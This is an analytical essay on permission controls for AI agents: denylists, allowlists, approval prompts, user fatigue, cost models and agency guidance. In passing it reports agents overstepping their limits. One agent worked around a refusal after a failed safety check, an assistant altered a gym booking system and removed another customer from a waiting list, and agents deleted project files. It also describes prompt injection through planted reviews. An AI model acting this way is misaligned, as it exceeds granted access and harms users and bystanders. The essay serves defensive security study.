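Browser agents click buttons and fill in forms, often while logged in as the user. Their vendors restrict their access to certain kinds of site. When Anthropic first offered its Chrome extension to 1,000 testers in 2025, it blocked financial, adult and pirated content by default, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s new Claude extension runs in Google Chrome*. Anthropic appears to have relaxed the financial block since then. Its *Use Claude in Chrome safely* says the extension blocks adult sites and known piracy sites but asks the user before opening a financial site. However, an Anthropic troubleshooting page still lists banks, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges among the blocked categories. Google's agent in Chrome asks before opening sites that deal with banking or personal medical information, using what Google calls "a deterministic check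 against a list of sensitive sites", according to 9to5Google.

These categories mostly cover sites where a mistake by the agent would be expensive or embarrassing. A denylist works fairly well for such sites. Banks, for example, are well known, keep the same addresses for years, and have no reason to evade the list. But Anthropic thinks it has probably missed some sites in its categories and asks users to report them. If the list omitted a small credit union and nobody reported it, the agent could open its site like any other.

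Owners of sites that attack the agent, however, have a reason to avoid the list. An attacker can register a new address, publish a page with hidden instructions and have an agent read it within hours. The phishing lists took hours to catch sites that lasted only hours, and lists of pages that target agents may be faster or slower. Either way, the list doesn't protect the first agent to visit the page.

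Compromised sites are even harder for a denylist to handle. Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that hidden instructions can appear on malicious sites, in third-party content embedded in other pages, and in user posts such as reviews. An attacker can therefore make an ordinary shop's page hostile by posting a single review, without changing the page's address. The denylist's operator could respond only by blocking the whole shop, even though the user may have sent the agent there to buy something. Anthropic advises users to avoid unfamiliar websites and those with content from unknown people, but following that advice strictly would rule out most shops and forums.

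An allowlist of sites does not keep out the planted review either, since the review comes from an approved address. It does restrict where a hijacked agent can go next, and an attacker's brand-new site will not be on it. Anthropic uses this stricter default for organisations that have enabled HIPAA, the American rules on the privacy of health information. For them, the extension starts switched off, and after an owner turns it on, it cannot open any site until the owner approves specific ones or changes the default. SecurityWeek reports that Chrome also checks whether a new site is relevant to the task before the agent goes there. A site registered an hour ago can fail that check even if nobody has reported it.

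### What a denylist does well

Nearly every agent product still has deny rules despite these weaknesses, which apply mainly when developers use a denylist to prevent a general effect, such as deletion. A denylist works much better for blocking an action the agent has no legitimate reason to take, if the action has an exact, unchanging name and would do severe damage. The option that skips the deployment check nearly meets these conditions.

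A denylist works better when it blocks a whole tool. If a Claude Code user writes a deny rule containing only a tool's name, Claude Code leaves that tool out of the information it gives the model, so the agent cannot issue a command through it, however the command is worded. A company that has connected its agent to a payroll system can remove the tool that sends payments and keep the one that looks up holidays. It must still check that no remaining tool can send a payment by another route, but a system with a dozen connected tools is small enough to check by hand, unlike a shell.

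For rules that do match text, Anthropic has made deny rules apply more broadly than allow rules. If an agent chains several commands, one forbidden command blocks the whole chain, while an allow rule approves only the part it matches. If a file path is a symbolic link, Claude Code refuses access when a deny rule matches either the link or its target, but applies an allow rule only when it matches both. These measures address specific ways around a deny rule, and Anthropic still recommends a sandbox when a restriction must hold.

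Deny rules also protect against accidents. A careless agent tends to use the usual command, so *p* is high, and the refusal may alert the agent to its mistake. Deny rules protect less well against an overeager agent. The agent that skipped the failed safety check was trying to help, and a refusal prompted it to look for another way.

A deny rule interrupts the user only when the agent attempts a forbidden action, which is rare if the list is well chosen. In *Is Cursor Agent denylist not on settings UI now?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, one user who could no longer find the setting asked for a short list of high-risk commands that would always require permission, with safe commands running automatically. Another complained that the agent had deleted project files without asking. Two complaints are weak evidence of what most users want, but the request is reasonable, and Cursor now meets part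 of it in another form. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes fixed protections that can require approval before the agent deletes a file, changes anything outside the project folder or uses the browser, even when the agent would otherwise act without asking.

Finally, a deny rule can remain in force where other controls might be overridden or lost. In Claude Code's auto mode, deny rules apply before the reviewing model gets involved, and neither that model nor the user's apparent intent can override them. A user can also set a boundary in conversation, such as telling the agent not to push any code until a review is finished. The reviewing model will enforce this boundary, but it can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to make room, whereas a deny rule stays in the settings file. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* explains that an administrator's list of blocked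 sites applies regardless of what individual users permit.

In Claude Code, a user-installed extension, which Anthropic calls a mod, can approve a call that a deny rule refuses. This can happen on a developer's personal laptop, but by default it cannot happen on a machine with centrally managed settings or in a session that uses a Team or Enterprise login.

Because a deny rule can't be overridden case by case, a badly chosen one is more of a nuisance than a badly chosen approval prompt. A developer who has forbidden recursive deletion cannot approve the removal of one obviously harmless stale build folder, and has to edit the settings or delete the folder by hand. Developers who do this several times a week tend to remove the rule, so a rule lasts only if the agent almost never has a good reason to do what it forbids.

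## What a strict allowlist costs in open-ended work

Default-deny spares a developer from listing every harmful action, but it causes false refusals. Ranum expected few of them because, by premise 2, a user needs few things and knows what they are. That was plausible for the 30 programs on his own computer, but whether it holds for an agent depends on the job.

### Agents with a fixed set of tools

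Suppose a shop runs a refund agent with eight tools. The agent can look up a customer, an order, a delivery or the refund policy. It can also issue a refund, reply to the customer, close the ticket or pass it to a manager. The developer wrote all eight tools and the harness offers no others, so the list of tools is complete from the start. The developer still has to restrict the arguments, such as the amount of a refund. If a customer wants something else, such as a new delivery address, the agent can pass the ticket to a manager.

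*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tests a rule-based check on similar work, using a gate that can veto changes an airline-service agent tries to make. In one task, a simulated customer asks to cancel a reservation that meets none of the airline's conditions for cancelling, and the agent calls the cancellation tool anyway. The gate blocked none of the 49 changes in the benchmark's reference solutions. On an older version of the tasks it blocked 1 of 55, but that reference solution was wrong because it cancelled a reservation that did not qualify. These samples are small, and a gate that wrongly blocked 6% of legitimate changes would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of blocking none of 49.

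Refusals can raise task success. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that four rule-based gates that block forbidden changes raised success on a benchmark from 29.6% to 42.0% with gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model. The gain was almost the same in a second set of runs. With the stronger gpt-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that result comes from a small sample and was not replicated. The gates probably help because a forbidden change makes the task fail anyway, so blocking it loses nothing and gives the agent a chance to do something better.

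Both sets of gates apply conditions from a written policy, which is more precise than a default-deny list of tool names. They could be built because the policy already specified what an airline agent or its equivalent may do.

### Agents that learn what they need as they work

Nobody has written a strict allowlist for most of what a coding or research agent does. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent with a phone app. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can choose the permissions it needs, and a reviewer can read the code to check that it needs them. An agent has no finished program to inspect, only a request in ordinary language, and the next request may need quite different permissions.

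In their example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs to open that issue and comment on it, and it should have access to nothing else on the site. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which the agent needs to read but not write to. A permanent allowlist that covers both requests is too broad for each.

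The request may not determine what the agent needs. While summarising issue 745, the agent might find that it depends on another issue and decide to summarise both. Christodorescu and colleagues consider this desirable, since users want agents to fill in details missing from the request. An allowlist based on the user's words would block the agent from opening the second issue. But an attacker could write "see this other page" in an issue, so the developer can't safely permit every page that the first issue mentions.

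A strict allowlist omits more of the actions an agent needs when the job is longer. A research agent comparing rainfall records from ten countries might visit ten weather services that its developer has never heard of. One may publish its data in a format that only climate scientists use, so the agent has to find and install a library that reads it, then write a script to convert the files. Another may have moved its archive to a university's server. The developer could predict that the agent would fetch pages and run scripts, but could not list which ones without doing much of the research first.

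*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) builds on Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial and supports applying old security principles to agents. But it argues that fixed, hand-written access policies soon become inadequate because an agent's plans change with new facts and clarifications.

Both parts of Premise 2 therefore fail for these agents. These agents need many different actions over a month of work, and the developer discovers some of those actions only when the agent tries them.

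### How small gaps add up

An allowlist that covers nearly every call an agent needs can still interrupt most long tasks. If the list covers a share *c* of needed calls, and each call is covered or not independently of the others, the chance of finishing a task of *n* calls without a refusal is *c*ⁿ.

| Share of needed calls covered | 5-call task | 50-call task | 200-call task |
|---|---|---|---|
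| 95% | 77% | 8% | Under 0.01% |
| 98% | 90% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% | 82% |

If an allowlist covers 98% of the calls an agent needs, a short customer-service exchange will usually finish without a refusal, but a 200-call coding task will have four refusals on average and about a 2% chance of having none. To give a 200-call task a 90% chance of finishing without a refusal, the list would have to cover 99.95% of needed calls.

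The independence assumption makes these figures too pessimistic in one respect, because a task that needs an unlisted program usually needs it several times, while a routine task may need none. Suppose one task in ten uses an unlisted program for a fifth of its calls, and the other nine use only listed programs. The allowlist still covers 98% of calls overall, but 90% of the 200-call tasks now finish without a refusal.

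The remaining tenth almost never do. These tasks involve unfamiliar tools or data, and may well be the ones the developer most wanted help with. An average over all tasks can therefore make the allowlist look better than it feels to someone who uses an agent mainly for new problems.

Calls also affect one another. After a refusal, the agent may retry with slightly different wording and be refused again, or take a longer route with more calls, each of which could also be refused. The developer probably measured the 98% on past work, after adding rules for whatever had gone wrong, so coverage of future work is likely to be lower.

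By Premise 3, a refusal is visible, so somebody can add the missing entry. That helps if the agent will need the same action again. If the gaps are one-off scripts and sites that the agent visits once, each new entry allows something the agent no longer needs.

### How offices keep their allowlists

Organisations have long restricted which programs may run on office computers, and official guidance is fairly frank about the drawbacks. The main American guide, NIST's *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), strongly recommends allowlists for high-risk computers where security matters more than unrestricted use. For ordinary managed offices, it advises organisations to assess whether the protection outweighs the disruption. It describes allowlists as generally infeasible in homes and small offices, where nobody manages the machines centrally.

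In their view, an allowlist is practical when devices are centrally managed and have a consistent workload. A public kiosk that runs only a web browser meets both conditions. They count phones among the hard cases, because people value phones largely for the variety of apps they can get quickly and cheaply, and new apps appear all the time. They thought an allowlist could work on phones if an employer managed them tightly and ran its own app store, so that staff approved each app once for everybody.

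An organisation can start its list by scanning a clean computer, or by combining vendors' lists of known good programs with a list of its own software. Before enforcing the list, it runs the control in a monitoring mode, which lets every program start and records those a strict policy would have refused. The Australian Signals Directorate (2010), a signals intelligence and cyber security agency, gives similar advice in guidance last updated in 2017. It warns organisations not to copy existing malware into the list at this stage. It also suggests enforcing the list first on the computers of senior executives and their assistants, who are likely targets and usually run only a few programs.

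A strict allowlist needs continual upkeep. The most exact kind of entry is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, which changes whenever the vendor updates the program. Administrators then have to add the new hash so that the updated program can run, and remove the old one to block a version with known flaws. They can save work by trusting everything from one publisher or everything that the update software installs, but then each entry admits programs that nobody has examined. Sedgewick and colleagues don't estimate the cost of this work. They expect an organisation to need dedicated staff, as it would for antivirus software, and point out that a demanding system may still be cheaper than cleaning up after the attacks it prevents.

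An allowlist also needs a denylist. Most allowlists approve Microsoft's own programs by default, but attackers can use some of these to run their own code. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing application control* (2011, updated 2023) therefore tells organisations to add Microsoft's blocklist of such programs. It also tells them to check their rules at least once a year.

To use monitoring mode for a coding agent, a developer could let it work in a disposable copy of a project, record every call and list the legitimate ones. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a rule for estimating what such a list will miss. The share of future calls that match nothing in the log is roughly the number of patterns that appear exactly once, divided by the total number of calls. If a log of 10,000 calls contains 200 patterns that appear once, about 2% of future calls will be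 new, provided the future work resembles the logged work.

An agent that writes a new script for every problem produces many more one-off log entries than an office worker who uses the same email program every day. A developer can replace these entries with broader patterns, but a pattern that covers every Python script would permit nearly anything. If the agent did something overeager during the trial, the developer also has to notice it before it goes on the list, just as an administrator has to notice malware.

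### When the agent can find a permitted route

Defenders of default-deny can reply that a refusal need not end a task, because an agent can try another method within seconds. If the allowlist blocks a download program, the agent may be able to fetch the same file with an approved tool. The important number is then the share of needed calls for which the agent has no permitted way to do the same thing.

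If the agent finds a permitted route after half its refusals, a list with 98% coverage works like one with 99%. The chance of finishing without getting stuck then rises from 36% to 61% for a 50-call task, and from 2% to 13% for a 200-call task. If the agent finds a route after nine in ten refusals, the chances rise to 90% and 67%. The 50% rate roughly matches what Trębacz and colleagues reported, although a second model rather than a fixed list issued their denials.

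However, agents do not always choose a safer route. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) examined how eleven models chose among tools with different levels of access. Most sometimes chose a tool with more access than the task required, and many quickly switched to broader, more powerful tools after a tool failed. Agents may respond differently to a refusal by a permission policy than to a tool failure, especially if they learn the reason for the refusal.

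Default-deny contains an agent's tendency to work around refusals as long as the more powerful tools are off the allowlist. If the list includes a language interpreter, for example, the agent can use it to do what the policy has just blocked. Default-deny therefore works best with a list of narrow entries, but such a list also produces the most refusals.

A permitted route can also give a worse result. If the research agent can't install the library that reads the rainfall files, it might write a crude reader of its own and misinterpret some of the values. The task would still finish, but the false refusal would have caused a mistake in the comparison.

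Zhang and colleagues propose a softer refusal for personal data. When their system classifies a disclosure as unjustified, the agent can ask the user to justify it explicitly, since a simple denial might frustrate someone who expected the agent to work. This makes each refusal less disruptive but requires someone's attention, and users who face many refusals tend to loosen the rules.

### When refusing costs less than running

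Whether refusals are worth their cost depends on what they prevent. Let *p* now be the chance that an unlisted action is harmful, *H* the cost of that harm (no longer the set of harmful calls) and *B* the cost of a false refusal. Running the action costs nothing if it is legitimate and *H* if it is harmful, so the expected cost is *pH*. Refusing it costs nothing if it is harmful and *B* if it is legitimate, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*B*. Refusing is cheaper when

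(1 − *p*)*B* < *pH*,

which is the same as

*p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*).

Suppose a false refusal costs 2 dollars of a developer's time, and the harmful version of the action would cost 10,000 dollars, perhaps by deleting a production database. The break-even value of *p* is 2/10,002, or about 0.02%, so the developer should refuse the action if more than about one in 5,000 such actions would be harmful. If the harm is instead a deleted file that costs 20 dollars to restore from version control, the break-even value is 2/22, or about 9%, so running the action is cheaper unless more than one in 11 would be harmful.

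If *p* is between 0.02% and 9%, it is better to refuse the first action and run the second. The table shows the outcomes for 1,000 unlisted actions, each with a *p* of 1%, where half risk the 10,000-dollar harm and half risk the 20-dollar harm.

| Policy for unlisted actions | Total cost if a false refusal costs $2 | Total cost if a false refusal costs $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse all of them | $1,980 | $49,500 |
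| Run all of them | $50,100 | $50,100 |
| Refuse the ones that risk severe harm, run the others | $1,090 | $24,850 |

When refusals are cheap, refusing everything is a decent policy and running everything is a terrible one, so a developer who can set only one default should refuse. But a false refusal might well cost 50 dollars if an agent working overnight gets stuck at eleven and nobody notices until morning. At that price, refusing everything costs almost as much as running everything, and treating the two groups differently costs about half as much as either.

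*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a rough idea of how large *p* might be. Eleven models each attempted 201 office tasks, and 15.2% of the 2,211 runs included a change the user had not authorised. Some tasks were deliberately ambiguous, which raised the figure. On the 156 clear tasks, 4.1% of the runs that achieved the user's goal also made an unauthorised change.

These are rates per run, but *p* is a rate per unlisted action. If each run contained ten unlisted actions and any unauthorised change was one of them, *p* would be about 1.5% by the first figure and 0.4% by the second. Both lie between the two break-even values, and would for any number of unlisted actions from 2 to 200 per run. The estimate is weakest on severity, because few of these changes would have cost anyone 10,000 dollars. The chance of severe harm is therefore lower than either figure, and it can't be calculated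 from this benchmark.

Developers would struggle to measure *p* themselves. To be 95% confident that it is below the 0.02% threshold for severe actions, they would have to watch about 15,000 randomly chosen unlisted actions of that kind without seeing a harmful one. For the 9% threshold for recoverable actions, 32 are enough. A developer can therefore learn within a few days that running the recoverable actions is reasonable, but will rarely have enough evidence to say the same of the severe ones.

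Past experience is even less reliable when there is an attacker, because someone who plants instructions in a web page will choose whichever harmful action the policy allows. After the agent has read a hostile page, a long record of innocent uploads is weak evidence that the next one will be innocent.

The formula's result also depends on whose harm the developer counts. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The harm was small, but it fell on a stranger, and the user may have been happy with the booking. A user who sets the policy may put *H* at zero in a case like this, although the gym would not.

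A false refusal is sometimes more dangerous than a wrongly allowed action. Sedgewick and colleagues warn that an industrial control system has to keep working even during an attack, and an allowlist might stop a harmless program that the plant depends on. If a false refusal does as much damage as the harm it was meant to prevent, the break-even value of *p* is 50%. Sedgewick and colleagues add that these systems run only specialised software, so an allowlist is easier to write for some of them than for an ordinary office computer. A plant's operator can then reasonably use default-deny because false refusals should be very rare, even though each would do serious damage.

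To use different defaults for different actions, a harness must identify which unlisted actions could do severe harm before it runs them. It can't do this reliably from the text of a command, but it can often sort actions roughly by where they take effect, since changes to files under version control can usually be undone, while data that has left the machine can't be taken back.

### What security agencies advise for agents

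Six security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which comes close to recommending default-deny. The agencies want organisations to restrict agents to an approved allowlist of tools and versions, and to deny access to any agent missing from a trusted register. They also want agents, by default, to stop in uncertain situations and refer the matter to a person.

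They also recommend denylists and explicit "do-not-do" rules, but they don't require a list of every permitted command. An organisation could therefore follow the advice fully and still approve an unrestricted shell.

They warn, puzzlingly, that agents may gain access beyond their intended privileges when an allowlist is incomplete or outdated. An outdated list can cause this if it keeps entries the agent no longer needs, but an incomplete list can cause it only if the system runs unlisted actions by default.

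The agencies tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards accordingly. This is close to the break-even calculation. Impact and reversibility determine *H*, and likelihood corresponds to *p*, but *B* has no equivalent. The omission looks deliberate, because the agencies want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency until standards mature.

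That preference makes sense for a power company or a defence ministry, where *H* is very large and capable attackers are looking for a way in. It fits less well with the agencies' other main recommendation, to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Those tasks have the least potential for harm, so false refusals are hardest to justify there, at least if the agent stays within them. The agencies doubt that it will, and they ask for controls that stop agents from moving on their own to riskier work.

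They would also require human approval wherever a mistake would do serious damage, and they give network egress (sending data out of the organisation's network) as an example. A refund agent that works entirely on the shop's own systems might never do this, but the rainfall agent does it every time it requests a page from a foreign weather service.

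## How approval prompts lead users to broad exceptions

A researcher whose rainfall agent asks permission before every request to a foreign weather service will soon want it to stop asking. Most harnesses allow this from the approval prompt, the message in which a person accepts or rejects one action. Besides "yes" and "no", the prompt usually includes a choice such as "yes, and don't ask again", which adds an entry to the allowlist.

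As premise 3 predicts, a prompt reveals the gap in the allowlist, and the user fixes it within seconds. But the fix is often too broad. Users find out that a new entry is too narrow when another prompt appears, but they get no sign when it also allows actions they would have refused. Saltzer and Schroeder's point about unnoticed permissions applies to every repair as well as to the original list, so repairs tend to leave the list broader than it needs to be.

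### The rule on offer

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the researchers asked Codex to replace one word in one file outside the project folder. Codex wrote a small shell script that checked whether the file existed, used the text-editing program `sed` to replace the word, and searched the file for the result. The approval prompt showed this script and included an option to stop being asked about `sed -i`, which edits files in place. Choosing that option would have allowed any edit of that kind. A rule matching the exact script would have been narrow enough but useless, because Codex was unlikely to write the same script again.

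Agents word their commands differently from one task to the next, so a user who adds only narrow entries keeps getting prompts. Users feel the most pressure to add broad entries for interpreters, because an agent may run a new script or snippet of code every few minutes. Users also learn very little from the prompts for these commands. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, `python3 setup.py` looks routine whatever the script contains.

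### The policy as written and the policy in effect

Suppose a developer's allowlist has twelve entries, and the harness asks for approval of everything else. Eleven entries are single commands such as `npm test` and `git status`. The twelfth allows `python3` with any arguments. The developer added it on a busy day, after six approval prompts in a row for small scripts.

The twelfth entry on this list lets the agent do nearly everything the developer's own account can do, with no one stopping it. Even a deny rule on `git push` gives little protection, because a Python script can run `git` itself. A colleague reviewing the settings file might well approve it, since the other eleven lines are harmless.

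Broad allowlist entries are common. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for the shell by June 2026. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have interpreter rules, which it considers essentially equivalent. It does not make clear whether these two figures are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a shell rule. If they cover all active users, 97% of the people who wrote a shell rule wrote a broad one. If they cover only the people who wrote a shell rule, about half of them wrote a broad one, which is nearly a quarter of all active users.

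Website owners had the same trouble with a browser feature that lets them list the sources a page may load scripts from. *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) found that 94.68% of the policies meant to restrict scripts were ineffective, and that 87.63% included a setting that essentially disabled the protection.

### Constant questions or none

Some users turn the checks off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in `bypassPermissions` mode, where unlisted calls run without a prompt. It also reports that 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. The second figure is hard to interpret because it combines users who work without checks every day with users who clicked "don't ask again" once, for `npm test`.

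Some of the sessions that bypass the checks probably run on disposable machines with little to damage, so bypassing them is not always careless. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and three said they paid less attention to permission requests when the agent worked in a controlled environment. Another gave impatience as the reason, saying that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

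Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, posted between February 2024 and March 2026 and covering 13 agent harnesses. The way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, some of which overlap with the 80, the prompt had shown a command without making its effects clear. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The setting covered all deletions, not just the few the user wanted to allow, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

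Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviews this work and describes users as facing a binary choice between giving the agent unrestricted access to files and having work repeatedly stop for approval. Users can also write narrow rules, but these help only with commands that recur. The reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm, because people seldom post about sessions in which nothing went wrong. In more than a quarter of the published cases, the user had given up reviewing actions before the damage happened.

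### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August figures. Its March figure was 93%. Anthropic sees the newer figure as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The rate alone is weak evidence of that. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of prompts, and someone who never looks approves 100%. Real users reject about 30 prompts in every 1,000, so at that rate at least 29 of the rejections have some cause other than danger, such as a wrong file name or a preference for a different method. A user could reject 30 harmless prompts and still approve the dangerous one. The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous. Users may have grown less attentive, the agent may have started proposing better commands, or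 the two samples may differ.

Anthropic also compares approval prompts with plans, the outlines of intended work that Claude Code presents before it starts. Users reject 39% of plans, so they don't accept everything they are shown. But a plan gives a user far more to disagree with than a single command does. A user may reject a harmless plan because they would rather use a different library, so the comparison can't show whether users pay closer attention to plans.

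Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 practitioners about how they handle permission requests. 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default, though people tend to overstate their own care in surveys. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most (76.6%) said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which would be sensible if dangerous requests were easy to pick out.

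In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action. They found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review, and 21% did so for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Careful code review would not make up for approving actions without close review, because a command can leak a password without leaving any trace in the code.

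Among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey cannot establish a cause, and knowing about incidents probably doesn't make anyone careless. But the result gives little reason to hope that companies can solve the problem by warning their staff.

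### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Measuring attention properly requires prompts that the experimenter knows are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

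Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the dangerous command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Auto mode's reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who saw the command early in a session rejected it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic sells the product and published the result to explain why it was replacing manual prompts as the default, so an independent replication would be useful. The setting was also artificial. The testers were not working on their own code, had no data of their own to lose, and may not have known which files in the test project mattered. A developer whose command could affect a real database has more reason to read it, so 13.6% may understate the rate in ordinary work. However, the planted commands were more obviously dangerous than many harmful calls, such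 as the guessed job cancellation.

The fall from 17% to 5% fits psychologists' finding that people notice a warning less each time it is repeated. Some of the fall could have another cause, because Anthropic does not say how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who worked fastest and read least from the start.

A separate experiment, Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), had a similar result. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, some of which went beyond what the user had asked for. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, people had explicitly approved most of these excessive actions when the agent asked.

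### How much a reviewer has to catch

Asking a person adds a third option to the break-even calculation for unlisted actions, in which *p* is the chance of harm, *H* its cost and *B* the cost of a false refusal. Let *c* be the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches, and *a* the cost of answering one prompt. If the reviewer approves every legitimate action, the expected cost of asking is

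*a* + (1 − *c*)*pH*.

Running the action costs *pH*, so asking is cheaper than running when

*a* < *cpH*.

Refusing costs (1 − *p*)*B*, so asking is cheaper than refusing when

*a* + (1 − *c*)*pH* < (1 − *p*)*B*.

Suppose one unlisted action in 1,000 would cause $10,000 of damage, a false refusal costs $2, and the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour. A two-second glance at a prompt costs about 3 cents, and a careful 15-second reading costs 25 cents. The table gives the expected costs for 1,000 such actions. The rates of 5% and 13.6% come from Anthropic's testers, and the 90% is invented.

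| Policy for unlisted actions | Reviewer's time | Harm or false refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run all of them | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Ask someone who glances and catches 5% | $33 | $9,500 | $9,533 |
| Ask someone who glances and catches 13.6% | $33 | $8,640 | $8,673 |
| Refuse all of them | $0 | $1,998 | $1,998 |
| Ask someone who reads carefully and catches 90% | $250 | $1,000 | $1,250 |

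Asking the careful reviewer is the cheapest policy. Asking someone as inattentive as the average tester costs about $1,300 less than running everything, but more than four times as much as refusing everything. A reviewer who spends 15 seconds on each prompt has to catch about 83% of harmful actions before asking becomes cheaper than refusing.

These figures overstate how well prompts work, because they assume that a reviewer sees every action. If a quarter of sessions have no prompts and are as risky as the others, a catch rate of 13.6% in the rest is about 10% overall. A broad allow rule likewise reduces *c* to zero for everything it covers while it stays in the settings file.

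If each false refusal costs 50 dollars, refusing all 1,000 actions would cost 49,950 dollars, much more than using even an inattentive reviewer. But the 50-dollar figure is based on an agent being stuck overnight with nobody watching, and in that case an approval prompt would also go unanswered until morning.

The formula also explains why people stop reading prompts. If the worst outcome is a deleted file that costs 20 dollars to restore, and one action in 1,000 leads to it, a perfect reviewer spends 25 cents on each prompt to save an average of 2 cents. A developer who approves those prompts unread is behaving sensibly. But prompts about recoverable and severe actions look much the same and arrive mixed together, so developers start approving severe actions unread too.

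### Keeping the exceptions narrow

The obvious remedy is to drop the prompts whose protection isn't worth the interruption. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem called YoloFS that does this for file operations. It keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, so the agent can edit and delete inside the project without asking. By default, it still asks before a program reads a file in the user's home directory, for example, because if the program reads a password there, nobody can undo that. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 answers from the user per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and it succeeded about equally often. Codex also averaged 0.4 without YoloFS. A program accepted every request in these tests, so the results measure interruptions but not how well people would have judged the requests.

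Fewer prompts will not be enough if people remain as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, compared with the 83% needed in the example. The remaining prompts would also have to be easier to judge. If a routine build command starts a hidden script that tries to read the user's private login key, an ordinary prompt shows the build command, while YoloFS shows the path of the key. More people would probably refuse the YoloFS prompt, though nobody has yet tested this on people. Wu and colleagues offer weak support for the idea. They found that developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, less often approved four sensitive kinds of action without close review.

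Holding changes apart also reduces *H*, which helps even when the reviewer is careless. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command secretly destroyed or overwrote files. With YoloFS, the agent saw a list of changed files after each command, and in 8 tasks it noticed the damage and restored the earlier state. In the other 3, it accepted the damage as part of the job, but the user could still have rejected the changes at the end. In one of these, a deployment script deleted the source folder after copying it, which a tired user might also have accepted.

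Harnesses could also suggest narrower rules. A rule about a command is either so exact that it never matches again or so broad that it covers other uses, as the `sed` example showed. A rule about a file or folder can be narrow and still apply the next time, because the agent will often need the same file even if it uses a different command. In YoloFS, the user's answer covers the path, whichever program opens it. A rule for one weather service's address would work in much the same way for the rainfall agent. However, YoloFS controls only files, so a script allowed to read a file could still send its contents elsewhere.

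Salerno and colleagues advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. A harness that suggested a permanent rule after the fifth approval in a row would do so when the user was least likely to read it.

Giving rules an expiry date limits the damage a bad rule can do. The developer who allowed all of Python for one afternoon would have to decide again later, perhaps when calmer. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a system that gives an agent time-limited permissions for a subtask and withdraws them when the subtask ends. An entry that was safe when added can also become dangerous later. Roth, Barron and colleagues found in *Complex Security Policy* that attackers could bypass seemingly secure script allowlists through listed domains whose registrations had expired.

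When a rule expires, its prompt comes back. A developer with 20 rules that expire monthly would face at most 20 extra prompts a month, which is hardly noticeable. If the same rules expired after every session and the developer ran five sessions a day, they could face 100 extra prompts a day, which would bring back the fatigue that led to broad rules. Expiring only the broad rules quickly would keep the number down, and the narrow ones could last longer because they do little harm if forgotten.

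A company can also take the decision away from developers. Its administrators write one allowlist for everybody and block developers from adding entries, so a developer can't allow every Python command just to finish a job. But someone has to handle requests for new entries, and if a developer waits a day for an answer, a false refusal costs far more than 2 dollars.

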